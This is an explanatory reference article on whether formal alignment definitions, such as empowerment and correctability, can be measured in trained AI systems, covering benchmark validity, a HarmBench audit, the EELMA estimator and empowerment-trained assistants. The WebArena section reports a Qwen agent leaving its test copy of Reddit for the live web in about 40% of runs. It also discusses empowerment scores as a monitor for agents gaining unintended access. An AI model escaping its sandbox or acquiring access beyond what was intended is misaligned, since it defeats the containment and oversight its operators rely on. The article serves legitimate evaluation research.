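# Measuring formal definitions of AI alignment in trained systems

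## What has to be true of a quantity before anyone can measure it?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some researchers write mathematical definitions of properties that a safe system should have, such as leaving people with options, having few side effects, serving a goal it is unsure of, or accepting correction and shutdown. They usually develop these definitions first in small artificial worlds, where every term in the formula has a known value. In a trained system such as a large language model, those values aren't known in advance. Anyone who wants to know how much of a property a particular model has must estimate it, mostly from what the model does, and some terms in some definitions cannot be estimated at all.

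Most of the safety figures in circulation are benchmark scores, which usually give the share of a fixed set of test prompts on which a model behaved acceptably. Developers cite these scores in the documents they release with new models, and regulators increasingly rely on them, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) observe in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. A benchmark produces a number, and people then argue about which property it measures, whereas a formal definition specifies a property that may never be measured.

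### A robot, a crate and a doorway

In a toy example, a single doorway connects rooms 1 and 2 to rooms 3 and 4. A robot on the side with rooms 1 and 2 is holding a crate that it has to put down. It can set the crate down in the doorway, which takes one step and blocks the doorway for good, since nobody can move the crate afterwards. Or it can carry the crate to a free corner of room 2, which takes three steps and leaves the doorway open. A person starts in room 1 and in one move can stay there or walk to any room that the crate has not cut off. The robot does not know whether the person needs rooms 3 and 4 every day or never.

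A Markov decision process is a model of a situation like this one. It lists the states the world can be in (here, the positions of robot, crate and person) and the actions the agent can take. It also gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Finally, it includes a reward function, which encodes a goal by assigning numbers to states or actions. The robot's reward function might add a fixed amount once the crate is down and subtract a little for every step, regardless of the doorway or the person.

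A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. "Always use the doorway" is a policy, but the rule can also be random, such as choosing by coin toss. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of observations and actions, such as the robot's three steps to the corner and what it saw on the way.

The last piece of vocabulary is the Q-value, the best total reward that the agent can still expect after taking a given action in a given state:

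*Q\**(*s*, *a*) = the maximum over policies of E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …], starting in state *s* with action *a*

Here the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and *γ*, the discount factor, is a number of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that anyone who knows *Q\** can get an optimal policy from it by taking the action with the highest value in each state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also defines *Qᵖ*-style values for a fixed policy, meaning the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action and then acts as it usually does. The difference matters a good deal for a trained system, because recordings show how the system usually acts, while *Q\** depends on the best it could have done, including actions it has never tried.

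To apply any of this to a language model, someone has to define the states and actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The next state is the old text with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model itself. For models that work as agents, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a coarser alternative in which one action is a whole reply or command, the environment responds, and the model observes only part of the environment's state. In this setting, *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) defines the state as the entire history of actions and observations.

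These descriptions are all correct, but they can give conflicting answers to the same question, such as how many futures an action leaves open. If we describe the system token by token, every action leaves the same number open, because any text can follow any other text up to the length limit. But deleting a folder closes off futures that listing its contents does not if we describe the system turn by turn.

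### From an idea to a number

Measurement starts with an informal concept, such as the idea that a good assistant leaves people free to act. Somebody then writes a formal definition, for instance the number of rooms that the person can still reach. Next, somebody approximates that number from recorded data, using a procedure called an estimator. Finally, somebody compares the estimate with the true value in a case where it is known.

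Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe much the same sequence for evaluations of generative AI, adapting a framework from the social sciences. They start from a "background concept" with its competing meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments for that definition, apply them, and then question the results. They keep these levels separate because users, policymakers and the people affected can debate whether a definition captures the idea without knowing any machine learning, whereas whether the instrument captures the definition is a technical matter. Many evaluations are built without this definition step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which rested on a contested definition or on none.

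Formulas have one advantage over concepts such as demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues' main example, which has no agreed true score to check estimates against. In a small enough world, anyone can find a formula's true value by counting the rooms. That count can show whether the estimator is accurate, but not whether counting rooms was a sensible way to make "options" precise.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates the gap between a definition and its estimator. Its alignment score depends on whether a model's answers fall in a set of aligned answers, which is left deliberately abstract. In practice, a second model acts as judge and decides which answers belong in the set. The average verdict over *N* sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of the share that the judge would approve, and its sampling error shrinks as *N* grows. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard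 error is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Larger samples do not correct the judge's own mistakes. If the judge approves one bad answer in ten, the estimate will still count those answers as aligned after a million samples.

A model's measured safety can depend heavily on which scorer judges its answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and scoring procedures, then tried every combination on 13 open models. They generated each answer once and passed it to all five scorers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Across all combinations, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), although they call this comparison suggestive because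 they tested so few models.

Even with a perfect judge, one figure can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may look alike, but the second is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample from that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

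The meaning of the units also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers agree on little about which conditions make measurement possible, but some cautions are old and uncontroversial. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Likewise, a side-effect score of 0.4 may not mean twice the damage of 0.2, and a scale that only ranks systems doesn't justify averaging their scores.

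### Five tests

The following arrangement is this reference's own. It sets out the conditions that would have to hold before a figure for a trained system could count as a measurement of a formally defined quantity.

1. Are the variables specified for the real system? The four rooms come with a list of states and actions. For a language model somebody has to choose, and two teams that choose differently are measuring two quantities under one name. The same goes for the human side: a definition that refers to what the person can do needs a list of what the person can do.

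2. Would unlimited data of the available kind fix the quantity? If so, the quantity is identifiable from that kind of data. Suppose all anyone has is recordings of the robot carrying its crate to the corner. A robot that cares about the person's access would produce them, and so would a robot whose reward function just happens to pay extra for crates in corners. A million more recordings would not tell the two apart. One trial with the corner already full might. (Several theorems say how far behaviour can reveal goals in general.)

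3. Is there an estimator with known error at feasible cost? A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different replies of ten tokens each, so any formula that sums over all possible replies needs a shortcut, and the shortcut needs an error bar. Error bars are not yet a habit in the field. In the same review of 445 benchmarks, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

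4. Does the estimate match the true value where someone can compute it? The four-room world is small enough to enumerate by hand. Success there is weak evidence about a system many orders of magnitude larger. Failure there is hard to explain away.

5. Does the measure stay valid when developers train a system on it, or when the system recognises the test?

The tests come in this order because each depends on the one before it. A quantity can't be identified until its variables are settled. If the data can't determine the quantity, an estimator will usually still return a number, but that number will largely reflect the assumptions of the estimator's designers. A definition that fails a test can still be a good definition, but whatever researchers report in its name is a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the one the definition names, and they need to argue for the connection between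 the two.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that measuring misalignment is circular. To measure how far a system departs from the true objective, people must first write that objective down. Misalignment arises because they can rarely do so, and if they had a reliable measure of the gap, they could use it to write a better objective. This seems right for any definition that includes the person's true reward function. The argument is weaker for other definitions, since experimenters can count the rooms a person can reach without knowing what the person wants. In an artificial world, experimenters also write the true objective themselves, so they can at least measure how far an estimator strays from it. How much the number of reachable rooms matters to the person is a separate question, of a kind psychologists have studied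 for about seventy years.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that its users take it to measure. That property, the "construct", is something nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Under the strict account in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes the mercury expand.

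Causes are hard to establish, so in practice researchers mostly look at correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the example of mathematics tests. Across many models, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on a history trivia test (discriminant validity). If every score correlates with every other, researchers have no grounds for claiming that the benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular. This is harder to sort out for language models than for people because model size is an obvious common cause, with larger models doing better at most things. Kearns finds that the "abilities" that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

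Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among safety benchmarks that share a label, such as refusal or bias, the correlations were often weak and sometimes negative. Sharing a scoring format was more strongly associated with similar rankings than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression on both. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a commonly reported bias score, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations do not show that any single benchmark is flawed, because a concept like bias may have several independent dimensions.

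Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared model rankings by category and found an average correlation between benchmarks of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, privacy correlated with the other categories at 0.69. A model's privacy rank thus depended more on which benchmark was used than on how the model handled privacy. Even fraud passed the usual criterion only narrowly, at 0.842 against 0.813.

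A score can also be very precise without measuring any single property. For example, the average of a person's height in centimetres and age in years can be calculated to six decimal places and will come out the same every time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes from the measurement sciences the distinction between precision, which is how stable repeated measurements are, and accuracy, which is how close they are to the true value. Of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on the share of passes and failures. One of its examples is HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, which reports a single attack success rate across quite different kinds of harm.

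### The HarmBench audit

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single property could underlie the HarmBench score. It examined a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, one of the best candidates for such a safety property because developers train for it directly. The results came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets plausibly target refusal. On three of those, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, too high to distinguish most models, while HarmBench's average of 67% was low enough to do so.

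The data form a table of 81 models by 398 prompts. Two language models had scored every answer on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. The prompts come in three types: 199 plain harmful requests, 99 "contextual" ones that embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, the standard statistics of examinations. In its simplest useful form, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is *σ*(*aⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *bⱼ*)), where *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the item's difficulty, *aⱼ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *σ* converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Under this formula, a model with a single ability can pass some items and fail others because the items differ in difficulty. If one ability is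 enough, giving each model several should not improve predictions by much. To test this, they hid a fifth of the responses, fitted the single-ability and multiple-ability versions to the rest, and scored each version's predictions of the hidden responses by log-loss, where lower is better. They repeated this over five different splits.

| Version fitted | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
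|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1 | 0.470 |
| One ability, plus a minimum pass rate for each item | 1 | 0.322 |
| Several abilities, items free to draw on all of them | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| One ability for each type of prompt | 3 | 0.258 |
| One ability for each domain of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The top row exaggerates the contrast. An even simpler one-ability version, which treats all items as equally sharp, reached 0.330, so the 0.470 is probably partly due to poor fitting. The fair comparison is between 0.322 for the best one-ability version and 0.258 for the three-ability version. These scores mean that the two versions assigned the actual outcomes probabilities of about 72% and 77% (geometric means). The gain is modest but consistent, since the three-ability version did better in all five splits, from every one of twenty random starting points.

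Copyright seems to be a large part of the reason. Abilities on plain and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while ability on copyright requests correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training and only partly on whether it classifies the request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, assuming two abilities still gave better predictions than assuming one in every split, but the gap was small (0.278 against 0.293), and they do not take it as proof of two distinct properties.

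They also compared models by developer. If one property drives the responses, two models with equal overall ability should have the same chance of success on any given item, whoever built them. When models were matched on a single overall score, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed on 13 items. When the three types of prompt were scored separately, they differed on only one. Some apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining different properties into one score. Real differences within a type of prompt remain possible, though, and the groups had only 21 and 11 models.

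The 81 models are not independent, since many share a developer and a training pipeline, and the table includes any errors the two judges made. HarmBench's original scoring procedure might also give a different pattern. For HELM's version and this pool of models, however, one dimension is too few, though the data are not enough to determine how many there are. A model that fails only the 99 contextual prompts gets the same total as a model that fails only 99 copyright prompts, but only the first complies when someone puts a dangerous request in a story. Testing for a single dimension requires only a table of which models passed which items, and comparing developers also requires a record of who built each model. Researchers could run both analyses just as well on item-by-item scores offered as estimates of a formally defined property.

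## Can power over the future be measured?

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a formula for how much control an agent has over what happens next. The researchers had noticed that many of the things animals and people strive for give them more options. Money gives a person more options, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and a sugar-rich spot gives a bacterium more time and so more places to move to. Strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity to cover all these cases, whatever the agent's goal, and they took it from the theory of communication.

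Some AI researchers now use the formula to estimate how much control an AI agent has over its surroundings, while others use it to train AI assistants to increase a person's control. Training assistants this way is closer to the idea of leaving people with options, but most published estimates for language models are of the agent's own control.

### Options in bits

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action *A* and a later state *S*, it is

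*I*(*A*; *S*) = E[log₂ (*P*(*s* | *a*) / *P*(*s*))]

where E is the average over the agent's actions and the states that follow them. The fraction compares how likely the later state was given the action with how likely it was overall. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

This value depends on how often the agent takes each action. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the highest value that any set of frequencies could give:

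Empowerment = the maximum over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the agent's action, or sequence of actions, to its later sensor readings.

In the four-room example, the person can reach any of four rooms in one move, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the crate in the doorway, they can reach only two, so their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the number of options always lowers empowerment by one bit, whether that means closing two rooms out of four or 500 out of 1,000.

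Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. If the sensor only registers which page is visible, the two actions have the same outcome, but if it also registers the moving hand, the outcomes differ. They count only what the agent itself can perceive. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) later described the quantity as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". In the four rooms, if we only record which side of the doorway the person is on, the same crate takes them from 1 bit to 0.

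To compute the maximum, we need to know what would follow every available action, including the ones the agent never takes. Recordings of a person or a deployed model don't contain that. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore work with effective empowerment, which uses the agent's actual policy:

Effective empowerment = the average over visited states *s* of *I*(*A*; *S*₊ | *s*), with actions chosen by the agent's own policy

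*S*₊ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. (Myers and colleagues sum the values over time, giving later ones less weight, while others average them.) If the recordings include the full state, enough of them would determine this quantity, so it is identifiable, unlike the maximum. But it ignores options that people have and don't use. The table below assumes that once the doorway is blocked, the person splits their time evenly between the two remaining rooms.

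| How the person used the rooms before | Effective empowerment, doorway open | Effective empowerment, doorway blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All four equally | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Rooms 1 and 2 equally, the others never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Room 4 nine days in ten, otherwise rooms 1 to 3 equally | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |

Empowerment itself falls from 2 bits to 1 in every row. In the middle row, the person loses two rooms but the effective value doesn't change. They may never miss those rooms, or they may need one in an emergency. In the bottom row, the effective value rises even though the robot has cut the person off from the one room they nearly always want. The value was low before only because the person's choices were so consistent.

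### From transcripts to an estimate

In a small environment, we can estimate effective empowerment by counting how often each state follows each action. This doesn't work well when states are described in text, because a program that compares strings treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces a method called EELMA to deal with this problem.

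The method starts with transcripts of an agent and extracts triples consisting of what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed some steps later. A pretrained text model turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network then reduces each list to 32 numbers.

Further networks learn a matching task. Given an observation *o* and an action *a*, they have to pick out the later observation *o*₊ that really followed from a batch of *K* candidates, where the rest come from other trajectories. They do this by giving every candidate a score *f*, and training raises the right candidate's score relative to the others. This training objective goes by the name of InfoNCE. A second score, *g*, comes from the same task without the action. If training goes perfectly,

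*f*(*o*, *a*, *o*₊) ≈ log [*P*(*o*₊ | *o*, *a*) / *P*(*o*₊)] + *C*₁(*o*, *a*)

*g*(*o*, *o*₊) ≈ log [*P*(*o*₊ | *o*) / *P*(*o*₊)] + *C*₂(*o*)

Subtracting *g* from *f* cancels *P*(*o*₊), which can't be estimated directly, and leaves log [*P*(*o*₊ | *o*, *a*) / *P*(*o*₊ | *o*)] plus *C*₁ − *C*₂. The ratio inside the log is the one in the definition of mutual information. The EELMA estimate is the average of *f* − *g* over all the triples.

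The leftover terms bias the estimate. They arise because the matching task depends only on relative scores, so adding the same amount to every candidate's score changes nothing. Song and colleagues write that both terms vanish at the optimum as *K* grows without limit, and that some bias can remain at their batch size of 256. But the bias may persist however large *K* gets, since the argument about relative scores holds for any *K*. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) likewise gives the best possible score only up to an arbitrary term of this kind. One symptom is that EELMA sometimes returns negative values, though true mutual information is never negative.

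The definition also has a problem that no estimator can fix. Mutual information between an action and its results can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state therefore has an effective empowerment of zero, however much it could do by acting differently. Song and colleagues got varied actions by giving their agents many goals, which the estimator never receives as input. The resulting estimate therefore depends on the mix of goals the experimenters chose as well as on the agent.

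### How much control can a sample reveal?

InfoNCE's estimate of mutual information can't exceed log *K*, where *K* is the batch size. The estimate is the average of log(*K* × *s*), where *s* is the share of the total score that goes to the right candidate, and *s* can't exceed 1. The limit is 8 bits for a batch of 256, and measuring 20 bits of control would take a batch of about a million. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that once the true value is well above the limit, the error grows along with the true value.

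The 8-bit ceiling can be a problem even though EELMA's estimates for web agents are below one bit, because each of its two matching tasks has its own ceiling. A web page often reveals most of what will appear next in the session, whatever the agent clicks on. If the networks become nearly perfect at both tasks, they can learn little more from training about the difference that the action makes, which is what EELMA needs.

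A better estimator would still face a more general limit. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any procedure that uses *N* samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% probability for every possible distribution. They prove that, when *N* is at least 50, this bound will be no more than 2 ln *N* + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with at least 96% probability. That is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, however large the true value is.

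The proof is a version of the birthday problem. Suppose all *N* samples are different. They might come from a world with endless possible outcomes, or from one with some multiple of *N*² equally likely outcomes, where repeats would also be rare. The samples aren't enough to distinguish these worlds, so a safe bound has to allow for the smaller one, whose uncertainty is about 2 ln *N* plus a constant. Mutual information can't be larger than that uncertainty.

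A researcher can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming something about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos do the latter in an alternative estimator they propose. Guarantees are hardest to get for the agents with the most control. The limit hardly matters for an agent with half a bit of control per step, but it would matter for one whose single action is a whole program, which could determine hundreds of bits of what follows.

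### EELMA in games with known answers

Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates in two text games small enough for the values to be counted directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini navigated a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in the way. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with four disks and 81 possible arrangements. Across states, the rank correlation between the estimates and the counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94. As one would expect, an agent walled in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored highest.

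A rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be just as high if every estimate were double the true value. On average, EELMA gave 0.149 bits in the grid, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where counting gave 0.295. Because the grid estimate is above the counted value, EELMA's estimate is not a safe lower bound, even though each InfoNCE objective on its own is a lower bound.

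EELMA was designed to handle reworded observations, but its results were mixed when a language model did the rewording. Song and colleagues report root-mean-square errors per state of 0.048 bits in the grid and 0.127 in the Tower of Hanoi. Counting did far worse on the same reworded text (0.302 and 0.438). However, they also report an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, where the true average was 0.295. An average error of 0.27 is impossible if the root-mean-square error over the same states is 0.127, so the two figures must have been calculated with different states or different weights. EELMA seems to handle paraphrase well in the grid, but how well it does in the Tower of Hanoi depends on which figure one relies on.

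### EELMA on websites and tools

Empowerment has no true value to compare estimates with on a realistic website, so Song and colleagues tested whether it rises with task reward. They ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B in WebArena, a sandbox with working copies of a code repository, a forum modelled on Reddit, a shop and the shop's administration pages. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains, but the relationship was flat in the shop. The researchers suggest that reasoning about prices limited the agents there, since all of them already navigated the site easily.

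The reward is discounted, so a slow success counts for less than a quick one. The figures for the three OpenAI models show that this choice matters.

| Domain | Model | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
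| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |

On the Reddit tasks, o3 solved the most and had the lowest estimated empowerment. In the shop, the more tasks a model solved, the lower its estimated empowerment. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that the high correlations depend on counting speed as part of success.

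When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation with discounted reward fell to 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16 at best. With 16 unrelated points, a correlation at least as strong as 0.39 would occur by chance about one time in seven. Pooling is perhaps an unfair test, because some sites offer more places to go. If so, we can compare agents only within the same environment.

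A high empowerment estimate can come from a mistake. Qwen did badly on the Reddit tasks, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 trajectories (about 40%), it had left the test copy of Reddit for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, though they also describe it as confusion between the copy and the original. Either way, the estimate rose because the wider web offered more varied destinations.

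Something similar happened when Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent does customer service by calling software tools. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits), as did reward. On retail tasks, where the models solved only 3% to 7%, empowerment fell with size, because the smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool call and each kind produced its own error message. The estimator correctly measured the action's effect on which message came back, but the problem was that different error messages counted as different outcomes.

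In the test most relevant to safety, Song and colleagues changed the shop's administration site so that the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 trajectories, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, and neither carried a reward. The gap was clear for passwords alone but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because there were only 22 invalid attempts.

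They suggest using such scores to detect when agents gain more access than anyone intended. In this test, though, the prompt mentioned the page containing the passwords. The login was also authorised, but a login with stolen credentials would open the same pages and presumably get the same score. The comparison covers actions that the experimenters had already labelled, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise over a full day's work.

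All of these models are old. The newest, o3, came out in spring 2025, and every model in the table solved less than a fifth of its tasks. The retail result suggests that the measure works poorly when every model is failing, so stronger agents might give cleaner results. They might also come closer to the ceilings on what a sample can reveal. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since training the estimator added only about 5% to the cost of collecting the WebArena transcripts.

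### Giving the person control

If control is useful to people whatever they want, an assistant could try to increase it without first working out what a particular person wants. Myers and colleagues train assistants this way, using as reward an estimate of the person's effective empowerment, from the same pair of scores that EELMA later adopted. They also prove a theorem that connects this quantity to what the person actually gets:

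√*E* ≤ (*β*/e) · *J*

*E* is the person's effective empowerment, *J* is their average reward across all the goals they might have, *β* is how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. For a long enough time horizon, the inequality gives a lower bound on the average reward, and this bound rises with empowerment.

The proof has two main steps. First, in the very long run, a person's actions are connected to where they end up only through their goal, so the actions can't carry more information about the distant future than about the goal. Second, actions carry information about a goal only if some of them serve it better than others, because someone for whom every action is equally good would choose at random. A person whose actions carry a lot of information about their goal must therefore be getting a fair amount of reward.

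One of the proof's two main assumptions is that every state stays reachable. This is the basis for the claim that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now. An immovable crate in a doorway violates the assumption, so the argument doesn't cover the permanent loss of options, which safety researchers worry about most.

The other assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread uniformly over the states of the world. Suppose the robot has to block either room 4 or both rooms 2 and 3. Blocking room 4 leaves three rooms open (1.58 bits of empowerment), and blocking rooms 2 and 3 leaves rooms 1 and 4 open (1 bit). If the person is equally likely to need any of the four rooms, blocking room 4 is the right choice, because they can then reach the room they need 75% of the time rather than 50%. But if they need room 4 on nine days out of ten, and the other three rooms equally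 often on the remaining days, blocking room 4 lets them reach the room they need only 10% of the time, compared with 93% if the robot blocks rooms 2 and 3.

Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of goals would need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. Writing that term requires knowing which goals are common, and the approach was attractive mainly because it avoided that question. They also give an example in which keeping options open conflicts with what people want. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason.

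Their experiments used simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, the assistant played with a policy that imitates human players. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the empowerment-trained assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that inferred rewards. The empowerment-trained assistant also came first in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. These are game scores, so they are better evidence for the training method than for the claim that the number measures a person's control.

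### Completing the obvious

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They don't estimate mutual information at all. They take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and ask a language model how predictable the next stretch is. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest continuation that satisfies

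−log₂ *P*(continuation | program so far) < *η*

With *η* = 0.32, the model has to give the whole continuation a probability of at least 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three have a combined probability of 0.86. Adding the fourth would lower it to 0.43, so the suggestion stops after the third.

The link to empowerment is that the information a programmer's next token carries about the future program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token. When the token is predictable, typing it gives the programmer hardly any control, so the assistant may as well type it and let the programmer take over at the next real decision. Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from one sample, the token that appears in the program, and assume that the language model's probabilities resemble the programmer's.

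This is only an upper bound, so predictable text must have low empowerment, but unpredictable text may have low empowerment too. The name of a temporary variable, for example, can be hard to guess even though the choice makes no difference to anything. So the method identifies what an assistant can safely take over, but some of what it leaves to the person may be unimportant.

Ellis and colleagues tested their method on 554 competition problems, using one language model as the assistant and another, Gemma 3, to simulate the human programmer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. Gemma 3 had also written the "human" programs in the training data. When a larger Llama model simulated the programmer instead, the method again led to more solved problems than the baselines.

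They also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each tried two assistants on the same problem. One was the trained Llama model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Outcome | Empowerment-trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
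| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. It's harder to attribute this to empowerment, because the assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. Ellis and colleagues set *η* to 4 for this study, after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer that value. This setting allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16. None of the outcomes in the table measures how much control the programmers had.

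### The bystander's options

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce another's. Suppose the robot in the four rooms works for someone who never goes through the doorway, and the person in room 1 is a neighbour. Blocking the doorway doesn't harm the user, but it slightly reduces the neighbour's empowerment, which isn't part of the robot's objective.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often an assistant disempowers a bystander while helping a user. They simulated all three in small grids where the assistant moves boxes. They added up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. Each figure below is the share of 100 random layouts in which that happened.

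| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast in the bottom row to how each assistant handles the bystander's movements. The assistant that serves an inferred goal treats them as interference and freezes the bystander. The one that increases empowerment assumes the bystander moves at random when it computes the user's prospects, so it has already allowed for the movement and gains little by stopping it. More powerful assistants were not always worse for bystanders, and the objective made the most difference when the assistant was most powerful.

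These percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In some layouts the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves them there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes let them out. It would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that does nothing, since the bystander would stay trapped in that case too. The count also includes any loss, however small.

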